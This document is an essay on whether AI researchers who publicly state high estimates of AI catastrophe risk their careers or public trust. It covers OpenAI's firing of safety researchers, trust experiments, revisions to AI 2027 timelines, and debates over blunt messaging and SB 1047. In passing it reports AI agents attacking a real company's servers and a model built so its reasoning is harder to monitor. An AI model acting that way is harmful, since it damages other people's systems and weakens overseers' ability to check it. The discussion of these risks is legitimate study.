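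In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a reporter asked Donald Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. Trump said "No, I don't have any" and turned to the race with China, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*. He told another reporter, "We'll always have something to stop them", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’* (2026).

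Other politicians were more worried than the president. Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders, who agree on very little, both took the warning seriously. One anonymous industry source told the Los Angeles Times that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director seemed the most concerned in an administration that mostly wanted AI to advance faster.

Politicians had stopped laughing, but they were also hearing a different claim. Yudkowsky had predicted that everyone would die unless the world stopped building AI, while Evan Hubinger put the chance at more than 10 percent and worked for a company building the technology. By 2026, AI agents had also broken into a real company's servers. A senator that year therefore had better reasons to listen than a press secretary in 2023, whether or not the subject's reputation had improved.

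### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026. The company's security team suspected them of leaking details of the internal design of OpenAI's models to an outside researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The team called them in that September and asked them to unlock their personal phones, and it found that some of them had set their Signal messages to the outside researcher to disappear. The suspected leak seems to set their case apart from a firing for speaking out, which is the penalty company staff fear most.

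The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* identifies the outsider as Ryan Greenblatt. In early September, the news site The Information revealed that a new OpenAI model, Astra, used a design that makes its reasoning harder to monitor, and OpenAI thought Greenblatt was the source. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* reports that he denies receiving sensitive information from the researchers or giving any to the site. The same article gives a different reason for Wang's dismissal, which is that she had unintentionally read an executive's email, though she told nobody what was in it.

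OpenAI maintains that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company refers to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

The researchers say they never got a written explanation for their firing. Korbak's job had included being the main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. He says OpenAI told him it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to see what its agents were thinking. Balesni denies leaking intellectual property, according to The Indian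 Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without evidence OpenAI has kept private. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but also with the habits of people who work on security. Neither account involves anyone's p(doom). If OpenAI is right, it punished the researchers for mishandling secrets, and if the researchers are right, it punished them for specific criticism of how it builds its models. Such criticism threatens a company's plans far more than a general statement that AI might kill everyone.

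A dismissal can still discourage people from giving estimates. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three wrote that they feared the way OpenAI talked about their departure had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Wang warned remaining staff that they "could be next, without being told why". Employees who don't know what they could be fired for may avoid giving a 30 percent estimate of catastrophe on a podcast, even if the company would have allowed it.

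In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Other critics left by choice. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026, accused the industry of carelessness, and then appeared on Ezra Klein's podcast. Zvi writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson isn't especially worried about existential risk, so even a prominent resignation over safety doesn't necessarily reflect a high estimate of catastrophe.

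### Prizes, posts and a job kept

Geoffrey Hinton kept his reputation despite giving a much higher estimate than most researchers would dare to give. Four months after putting his own impression of the risk above 50 percent, he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics. The prize was for work he had largely done decades earlier, so it was not an endorsement of his forecast, but it does show that a committee of eminent physicists could judge his research separately from his fears.

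Yoshua Bengio received a prominent appointment after his high estimate became public. In November 2023, the British government chose him to chair what became the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence with advisers nominated by about 30 countries. The chair needed the trust of both worried and sceptical scientists, and Bengio's alarm evidently did not rule him out. It may have helped, since a researcher who dismissed the subject would probably not have wanted to spend years on it.

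Hubinger still led Anthropic's alignment science team the day after his post, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. A penalty could still come later, since an employer that resented the headlines would be more likely to pass him over for a promotion later than to fire him while the story was in the news.

### Who can afford to speak

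Hinton was old enough to retire when he began warning people, and Bengio had a university chair and a Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The social psychologist Edwin Hollander argued in 1958 that people earn "idiosyncrasy credits" by being competent and fitting in, and can later use them to express opinions that would get a newcomer into trouble. Both men had been earning these credits for decades. Tenure adds legal protection, because a university can't easily dismiss a professor for an unpopular forecast.

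A doctoral student depends on a supervisor's recommendation, and a young engineer from abroad may depend on an employer for a visa. The same risk of a bad reaction therefore costs them much more. Suppose a professor and a postdoctoral researcher each face a 5 percent chance of a penalty for giving a high estimate. The professor would lose a consulting contract worth $20,000, and the postdoc a career that would have paid $1 million more than the alternative. Their expected losses are

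professor: 0.05 × $20,000 = $1,000

postdoc: 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $50,000

The postdoc also has less to gain from speaking out than a Nobel laureate, because her warning, unlike the laureate's, probably won't make the news. She can reasonably keep quiet even if 19 out of 20 people in her position would suffer no harm if they spoke.

Seniority may also affect which opinions outsiders hear. Samuel Marks said that concern at Anthropic seems to rise with seniority. One reason may be that junior staff reveal less of their concern to colleagues who could influence their careers.

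Being young doesn't always make it harder to state a high estimate. A student who wants to join an AI safety group might meet more disapproval for an estimate of 0.1 percent than for a high one. Coxon was young and little known when he resigned, but he had worked at two of the richest start-ups in the world, and in November he pledged to donate his equity, which few people his age could afford to do.

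The people who speak are therefore a poor sample of the people who might. Imagine 1,000 researchers who privately hold high estimates. A hundred are eminent, and 1 percent of these would suffer a serious penalty for speaking. The other 900 are junior, and 30 percent of them would. If all the eminent researchers speak but only 10 of the junior ones do, the expected share of speakers who suffer is

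(100 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.30) / 110 ≈ 3.6 percent

If everyone spoke, it would be

(100 × 0.01 + 900 × 0.30) / 1,000 ≈ 27 percent

Speaking out was safe mainly for the people who did it, so the known cases alone would make it seem fairly safe for everyone. There is no record of what would have happened to the 890 who kept quiet if they had spoken.

Even those who do speak out may never learn how it affected their careers. Hiring committees and grant panels meet in private, and a rejected applicant rarely finds out whether someone brought up an interview about extinction. The applicant can also wrongly blame the interview for a rejection that had more to do with weak papers. News coverage makes retaliation seem more common than it is, because reporters write about a researcher who is fired, but not about one who gives a 20 percent estimate at a conference and keeps working as before.

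## Does a high estimate lower public trust in the person who gives it?

A researcher who keeps a job after giving a high estimate may still lose the public's trust. Social scientists have studied whether warnings of extinction make people more worried about AI or make them want to act, and how much people trust AI scientists in general. Trust in the person giving the warning is different from all of these. For example, people may take a warning seriously and still distrust the person who gave it.

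### Concern about the risk

Critics often say that warnings of extinction from AI distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Some participants read five headlines and short lead texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across topics.

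The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline significant result. This drop did not appear in the third experiment, which had more participants. Participants still thought immediate harms were more likely than extinction.

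Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including support for a petition and feelings towards AI, but not trust in anyone who gives a warning. Their results weaken the complaint that people like Yoshua Bengio draw attention away from other problems, but can't show whether readers think better or worse of him.

A live speaker can also raise people's estimates. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, then answered questions and counterarguments from the audience and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. The medians exaggerate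 the change because people chose from broad bands, and 50 and 70 percent are the midpoints of neighbouring bands. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times.

Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Two people are too few to show that experts found Soares less convincing, especially since nobody checked whether the ten were experts.

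Most of these listeners probably did not think Soares was a crank, because people rarely move towards the opinion of someone whose judgement they think is worthless. But they had chosen to spend an evening with the co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they may have been more receptive to him than the general public. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because Soares annoyed them, the results leave out people whose trust he lost.

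### Willingness to act

People can accept a warning without doing anything about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which messages about AI would get Americans to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 people in October 2025. Fifteen times, each person saw four messages and picked the most and least persuasive. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, though fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

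This method ranks messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if all six make people more willing to act. The ranking does not show that talk of extinction made anyone less willing to act, and respondents compared messages rather than the people who might deliver them.

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction works poorly as a theme because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Their survey did not test these explanations. They also mention an apparent counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that stirred the public. They attribute its effect to viewers having seen pictures of Hiroshima and, in many cases, having lived through the Second World War. If they are right, extinction by AI may have become a more effective theme, because AI agents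 attacked a real company the summer after their survey.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked people why they reject such warnings. In its first survey, 59 percent of Americans agreed with the Statement on AI Risk and 26 percent disagreed. It then put the Statement to a new sample, in which 31.2 percent disagreed, and asked for reasons. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the answers of those who disagreed by theme. Other priorities, often climate change, came up in 36 percent of them. Another 23.4 percent said that AI would not cause extinction, 21.6 percent that it was not a threat yet, and 8.8 percent that humans would stay in control. (Some people gave more than one reason.)

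Distrust of the signatories is not among the themes. The closest comment is that "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies", and only 2.9 percent of the answers mentioned science fiction. But the Statement gives no probability, and people asked about Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent might have said more about Hinton.

### Trust in AI scientists

Americans trust AI scientists less than other scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared public views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general, using Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys of more than 1,500 adults each. Respondents rated each group from 1 to 5 on 13 items. Higher scores are more favourable on the four items below.

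| | AI scientists, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 | Scientists in general, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85 |

Walter and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the belief that AI science has unintended consequences, the item on which AI scientists scored lowest. AI scientists trailed climate scientists by almost as much on trustworthiness and shared values, but by much less on competence. Americans seem to doubt AI scientists' prudence and motives more than their ability.

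A high estimate could raise or lower public trust in the researcher who gives it. Someone who says that AI might kill everyone is agreeing with the public's main complaint, and may seem unusually honest. Listeners may also take the estimate as an admission that the researcher belongs to a reckless profession, particularly if the researcher works for a company that builds AI. The surveys asked about AI scientists as a group, so they don't show which reaction is more common.

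Liberals and conservatives differed much less in their ratings of AI scientists than in their ratings of climate scientists. Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did in 2023, but the gap for AI scientists in 2025 was 0.28. That gap may widen, because YouGov's polls suggest that worry about AI is becoming partisan.

### Experiments on a scientist's credibility

The best evidence about trust in speakers comes from climate science, where many researchers fear they will lose the public's trust if they take a public position. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and his colleagues at George Mason University showed more than 1,200 American adults a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him. The versions differed in how far Wilson went in calling for action. A member of the team describes the experiment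 in The Conversation. According to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*, five versions did no harm to his credibility or that of his colleagues. The exception was a post in favour of building more nuclear power plants.

With only about 200 people per post, Kotcher's team could have missed a small loss of trust. A single post also can't show what happens to someone who repeats a warning for years.

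Later work mostly agrees with Kotcher's. In *Does climate activism undermine scientific credibility?*, Reynolds (2024) reports a study in which joining climate protests did not damage researchers' credibility with students. For *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) gave 996 Dutch adults a text by an invented professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. Readers of a version that urged people to remove their tiles found the professor more credible than readers of a neutral version did, mainly because he seemed to care more about society. However, they were no more likely to feel called to action.

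The professor in the campaigning version also admitted some uncertainty and said he had removed the tiles from his own garden. Readers may have liked his candour or his example more than his advocacy. Garden tiles are also a much less divisive subject than human extinction.

Van Sebille and colleagues describe two earlier findings that may apply to AI. In a 2021 study, advocacy made a hypothetical climate scientist seem less objective but no less honest or trustworthy. In a 2012 study, a persuasive tone lowered trust, but only because people had expected the scientist to inform them, and the loss disappeared when the scientist was open about trying to persuade. An AI researcher who is introduced as a neutral expert and then campaigns for a ban may therefore lose more trust than one who is introduced as a campaigner.

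A p(doom) is a statement of risk, and a researcher can give one without recommending anything. Vraga, Myers and colleagues (2018) tested statements of this kind in *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*. They had 808 Americans read a newspaper article in which Dr Wilson, whose field was changed to match the subject, described the dangers of marijuana, climate change, flu or severe weather without proposing a solution. When the subject was controversial, the warning sometimes changed readers' view of his politics, which in turn changed how credible they found him. Liberals' view of his politics shifted most when he warned about marijuana, which conservatives tend to worry about more than liberals do. If fear of AI comes to look like a liberal opinion, a researcher could lose conservatives' trust just by giving a high p(doom).

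Dr Wilson's case applies only partly to AI researchers. Most climate scientists agree with his basic message, whereas an AI researcher who gives an estimate of 70 percent is near the top of the range among colleagues. Experiments on the public can also reassure researchers only about their credibility with the public, not with other scientists. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the fear of losing public credibility from the fear that other scientists will doubt one's ability to produce objective knowledge.

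No published experiment appears to have shown people the same AI researcher giving different probabilities of catastrophe and then measured how much they trusted the researcher. It would be cheap to run. Experimenters could write one biography and one interview, change only the figure to 1, 10 or 50 percent, and use the scale that van Sebille's team adapted from Kotcher's, which covers competence, integrity and goodwill. They should report the three separately, since a high figure might make the researcher seem less competent but more caring, and an average would hide both effects. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two versions, at the usual 5 percent significance level, they would need

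2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 392 people per version

or about 1,200 for all three, roughly as many as Kotcher recruited.

### Why survival does not refute a 10 percent estimate

Trust may also fall years later, when the catastrophe has not happened. Suppose one researcher gives AI a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within ten years and another gives it 0.1 percent. A listener who finds them equally credible at first, and assumes that one of them is right, is still alive ten years later. The probability that the first researcher's estimate was right is now

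(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 0.47

Suppose one researcher puts the chance of catastrophe this decade at 10 percent, another puts it at effectively zero, and we consider them equally likely to be right. If the decade passes without catastrophe, the probability that the first researcher was right falls only from 50 percent to 47, so survival is hardly any evidence against the estimate. If the first researcher had said 50 percent, the probability would fall to 33 percent, and if the estimate had been 95 percent, it would fall to about 5. Surviving the decade should therefore badly damage the reputation of someone who was nearly certain of doom, but not that of someone who said 10 percent.

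People who read that an expert sees a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone may forget the number and remember the warning as a prediction that it will happen. One person in the Rethink Priorities survey rejected the Statement partly because of a research paper they had written in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, adding, "here we are 39 years later". In late 2024 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing new systems that didn't end the world. Few prominent researchers had predicted that those systems would. Hinton, for example, said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans might be 5 to 20 years away, which could mean as late as 2043.

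Researchers who predict extinction cannot regain any lost trust by being right, since nobody would be left to give them credit. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) write that apocalyptic forecasts "are observed only in their failure". Even if every forecaster were excellent, the public record would contain only predictions that had failed and predictions whose dates had not yet passed.

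*The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) examines 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970. The dates given in 48 of them had passed by the end of 2020. All 48 were wrong, and many were stated with no uncertainty about the date. Forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online, and scientists mentioned it far more often than other people did. The public therefore hears most from the forecasters who are most likely to embarrass themselves, and may judge more careful forecasters by their record.

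A long run of failures can count even against cautious forecasters, but only if they were predicting different things. If people had given a 10 percent chance to each of 48 unrelated disasters, and those estimates were right, the chance that none of the disasters would happen is

0.9^48 ≈ 0.006

or less than 1 percent. Listeners would then have good reason to think that such forecasters exaggerate. But if 48 researchers all give a 10 percent chance to the same AI catastrophe, there is only one outcome to observe, and they should expect to survive it nine times out of ten. Their 48 apparent false alarms are worth no more as evidence than one.

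Giving a forecast as a number may protect a forecaster's reputation better than giving it in words. In *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, the psychologists Sarah Jenkins and Adam Harris and the geoscientist Murray Lark tested what people think of someone whose forecast seems wrong because an "unlikely" event happened or a "likely" one did not. Before people knew the outcome, they found the speaker equally credible whether the forecast was in words or numbers. After an unlikely event happened, they found the speaker more credible if the forecast had been a number, such as 20 percent, than if it had been "unlikely". *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, by the same researchers, studies the problem further. One explanation is that "unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening, while "20 percent" reminds people that it might.

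A failed warning of extinction is the opposite case, because the predicted disaster doesn't come. Numbers had an advantage in low-probability forecasts, so they may do little for a researcher who said 70 percent.

A warning can also look like a false alarm because people heeded it. In the 1990s programmers spent years correcting software that stored the year as two digits and might have failed in 2000. Little went wrong on 1 January, and many people concluded that the danger had never been serious. A researcher might put the risk from AI at 40 percent if nobody acts and 5 percent if governments do. If governments then act and humanity survives, critics could remember only the 40 percent figure and conclude that the researcher exaggerated.

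### When the authors of *AI 2027* changed their dates

Forecasters can lose credibility by changing their minds, even before any deadline passes. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills all humans by mid-2030. They did not claim to know the year, and Astral Codex Ten's post announcing the scenario, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

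By November 2025 progress looked slower than in the scenario, and Kokotajlo said publicly that his forecast was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The project then published a new forecasting model. In January 2026 newspapers covered the change under headlines such as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. According to that article, the forecast for AI able to code autonomously had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and the new horizon for superintelligence was 2034.

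In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the forecasters complained that some coverage had made them sound confident about 2027, and that several newspapers had attributed to Kokotajlo a forecast based on his colleague Eli Lifland's settings. Newspapers had also compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median, or something close to one, in the new forecast.

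The last mistake can create a false delay. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029, 10 percent in 2030 and 45 percent later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total passes 50 percent. A reporter who quotes the most likely year in one article and the median in another a year later will report a three-year delay, although the forecaster has not changed the forecast.

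Kokotajlo and Lifland had pushed back their forecasts, though by less than the headlines suggested. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for human-level AI from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland moved his from 2031 to the start of 2035. The headlines also presented these dates as when humanity would be destroyed. A later arrival might lower someone's p(doom) by leaving more time for safety research, but the new forecast contained no estimate of when, or whether, AI would kill anyone.

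The scenario also contained many smaller predictions that people could check. Rode and Fischbeck recommend making such predictions to anyone who wants people to believe their larger ones. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75 percent. Although critics can quote such results, forecasters who publish their own poor marks give everyone else a reason to trust their next forecast.

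Their forecast dates soon moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in early April, Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That month, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) still reported that the team had postponed its forecast for human-level AI to between 2029 and 2032. The forecasts became slightly shorter again in August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

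In November METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the original scenario. They all now expect that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

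Nobody seems to have measured how these revisions affected public trust in Kokotajlo. His median estimate for the arrival of human-level AI fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in November 2020, then stayed between 2027 and 2030 for the next five years. A reader who saw only the headlines might think his estimate was less steady, moving from 2027 to 2034 and back, and conclude that he was guessing. Forecasters should change their estimates when the evidence changes, sometimes to earlier dates and sometimes to later ones.

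The latest forecast will be easy to check, which puts its authors' reputations at greater risk. If the predicted AI doesn't exist by the end of 2027, they may be able to point to a deliberate slowdown, since Anthropic has already delayed training its next model. They stated that condition in advance, but many people will probably see it as an excuse.

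## Should a researcher state the number, soften it or keep it back?

A researcher who privately puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent can give the figure, say something milder or keep quiet. People who share her worry disagree about what she should do. Much of the disagreement is about tactics, because nobody knows exactly how listeners react to blunt warnings. Some of it is about honesty, which better evidence about listeners would not settle.

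### The case for bluntness

Nate Soares argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that listeners copy the speaker's attitude. They will treat the belief that AI may kill everyone as shameful if a researcher sounds ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if she talks about it as an obvious and serious threat. He also thinks that mild proposals look insincere beside grave beliefs. An official who is told that everyone might die and that the remedy is an annual report may suspect that the speaker wants something else.

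Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the real worry, which he thinks people can do politely. He objects when someone who believes the danger is substantial says that it deserves attention even if the chance is very small. A commenter on his essay made a practical argument against this wording, which is that people are often told to worry about improbable disasters because they would be so terrible, and have learned to ignore such appeals, as they would Pascal's mugger. A researcher who softens 20 percent to "even a small chance" replaces a strong argument with one that many listeners already distrust.

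A researcher can be blunt about the danger without giving a number. Soares complains that worried people get caught up in arguing about whether the risk is 25 percent or above 90, and then sound unsure when an official asks how bad things look. He would rather they said that companies are building superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a writer who is very confident that the world is in danger says they "detest" the p(doom) meme. So a researcher who leaves out the figure isn't necessarily hiding alarm.

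A researcher's estimate can still affect what they recommend. One participant in the discussion of Soares's essay said that someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent cannot honestly say that AI development "should stop" without saying how, because a badly managed stop could make many possible futures worse. He compared this to Iranian leftists saying that the Shah's regime had to end, which was right in a sense, although a great deal depended on how it ended.

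Soares's evidence that bluntness works comes mostly from praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and from meetings with officials. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse the book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they didn't have time. Most of the well-known people they reached through distant acquaintances, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, also endorsed it. Famous people who received unsolicited emails seldom replied, and most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment.

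A book's cover shows only the people who endorsed it, so 30 endorsements look equally impressive whether 30 or 300 people received the manuscript. Soares is open about this problem, but he and Yudkowsky lost track of their requests, so nobody can work out what share of the people they asked agreed. The national security group is better evidence because he gives the total. Even if he had picked the seven at random, five out of seven would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 29 to 96 percent.

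At one dinner Soares urged the other guests to tell an elected official what worried them. The boldest remark anyone made was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. The guests misjudged this official, but the dinner is weak evidence about officials in general, since those who accept such invitations are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, and some may say what they think their hosts want to hear.

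Soares also reports that none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would endorse it publicly. They apparently expected an endorsement to hurt their reputations, and politicians are usually good judges of that. His evidence shows that some people in power will listen to talk of extinction, but it doesn't show that speaking bluntly is safe.

### Confident without calling it obvious

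Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that a speaker should not seem ashamed, but also should not treat a claim as obvious when the listener finds it strange. Doing so, he said, may make the listener wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks she is an idiot. It also makes it harder for her to say that the claim isn't obvious to her and ask for the reasons. Shlegeris tries to signal which of his claims are harder to accept, for example by presenting "AI is a huge deal" as a simpler idea than "the AI might want to take our stuff". He admitted that a blogger had criticised one of his talks for treating odd beliefs as obvious.

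Soares answered that nobody should pretend to find something obvious or talk down to people, so he and Shlegeris nearly agree on manner. They disagree more about what the dinner showed. Shlegeris thinks it was evidence about which worries officials share, not about how to express them. He also thinks officials became more receptive mainly because AI improved. Soares replied that congressional staff had received him well since the summer of 2023, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 were already out by then, so the timing doesn't settle whether better AI was the main cause. An experiment could separate the effect of the worry from the effect of the speaker's confidence by varying each independently.

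### Protecting influence

Neel Nanda thinks that researchers inside an AI company can often do more good by protecting their influence and choosing when to speak out. In the 2025 discussion *Safety researchers should take public stance*, where some employees described their fear of speaking out, he argued that a public call for a ban would either go unnoticed or annoy the colleagues he hopes to persuade. He was more optimistic about writing an internal memo or sharing the most convincing examples of alarming AI behaviour in popular company channels. Media appearances are a small part of his work, so he accepts limits on what he can say in them.

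Soares suggested that researchers could mention in passing, in a friendly tone, that the race is reckless and that stopping would be better. He had in mind the Roman senator Cato, who is said to have ended every speech by calling for the destruction of Carthage. Nanda expected that a researcher who did even this would probably lose permission to talk to the media, but not their job. Soares thought a researcher in that position should consider leaving and telling the public why.

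Nanda's argument is strongest for one person deciding alone. If Geoffrey Hinton's warnings have not persuaded a government, one more person's probably won't, and the company may lose a useful critic. The argument is much weaker as a rule for everyone, because if all worried insiders follow it, officials who look to them will conclude that insiders aren't worried.

People who advise governments face a similar choice. Eli Tyre talked to a number of them while evaluating a grant and described their thinking in a comment on *Lying is cowardice not strategy* (2023), an essay attacking strategic silence. He believed that many feared an AI takeover more than engineered bioweapons but talked about bioweapons because officials found them more plausible. They also worried about newcomers "poisoning the well". For example, a clumsy enthusiast might pitch a policy to congressional staff, who would listen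 politely and laugh afterwards. If an experienced group proposed something similar six months later, the staff would already associate the idea with fools.

Tyre thought this danger was real and acknowledged that the advisers knew Washington far better than he did. He had heard second-hand of one person who lost standing there after admitting to serious concern about superintelligence. But he also suspected that the advisers' collective effort to sound respectable was keeping the subject from gaining acceptance.

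### Talking about something else

Another option is to lead with harms that people can already picture. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend this partly because existential risk came last in their message test. They take extinction risk seriously, and hope that concern about jobs and children will create demand for laws that also reduce the larger risks. As a sign that this could work, they note that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to AI.

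The strategy works only if the same laws help with both problems. Outside audits of AI models might reduce both harm to children and the risk of losing control of AI, but money to retrain office workers would do nothing about that risk. Soares adds that an adviser who talks only about nearer harms this year may exasperate officials by returning next year to say that everyone is about to die.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want less talk of p(doom) for a different reason. They want a "big tent" movement, and they think such talk ties AI safety to extinction and superintelligence, which harms a broader effort. In their 2026 preface in AI as Normal Technology, however, they say they aren't trying to stop safety advocates from using probabilities. Their advice is for the people who hear the figures, especially policymakers. A researcher who takes Gold's advice to drop the figure can still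 keep her message, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues ask her to put a different message first. If she thinks superintelligence is by far the greatest danger, changing her lead message is a much larger concession than dropping a figure, and listeners who later learn what she believed may feel that she manipulated them.

### California's SB 1047

Both sides in this dispute cite SB 1047, a California bill by Senator Scott Wiener about AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Soares describes the bill as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports, which understates it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to give the state attorney general their safety plans and be able to shut down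 models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm.

A friend of Soares who helped to draft the bill thought it was slightly too controversial and might have survived if it had been watered down a little more. Soares had advised the drafters to say much more explicitly that AI threatens human extinction. He thinks the veto and the wider reaction show that the cautious message failed. Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, for instance, described AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry or a gift to its largest companies.

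Opponents attacked the bill as alarmist. Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote to Wiener that the bill seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and neglected harms such as discrimination and misinformation (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Andrew Ng told KQED that start-ups would have to hire lawyers to guard against "purely hypothetical risks".

Supporters, meanwhile, were playing down extinction. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, told Lofgren that whatever people thought of "Terminator" scenarios, "those risks are not the focus of this legislation". He named new pathogens and massive cyberattacks instead. Nathan Calvin, who then worked for the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, told KQED that people could support it without finding such scenarios plausible. Wiener may have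 been sincere, but the Center had organised the Statement on AI Risk a year earlier, so opponents were bound to connect the bill with extinction. Its supporters therefore suffered some of the reputational damage of sounding alarmist, even though they had not based their case on extinction.

Newsom's stated reasons fit both accounts. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he praised work on "demonstrable risks" and asked for a law based on evidence about how AI was developing, which suggests he found the bill too speculative. He also complained that the bill covered only the largest models, even when they did harmless jobs, and ignored smaller ones in dangerous settings. That objection makes sense if AI is an ordinary product, but regulating the largest models first makes more sense if the fear is that the most capable ones will escape human control. The bill's supporters had avoided basing their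 case on that fear.

If a bill that was too alarming was about as likely to be vetoed as one that was too timid, the veto should not change anyone's mind. Soares concedes that the outcome did not distinguish between his view and his friend's. Shlegeris offers a third explanation, which is that AI companies and investors probably persuaded Newsom. They would have fought a stronger bill at least as hard.

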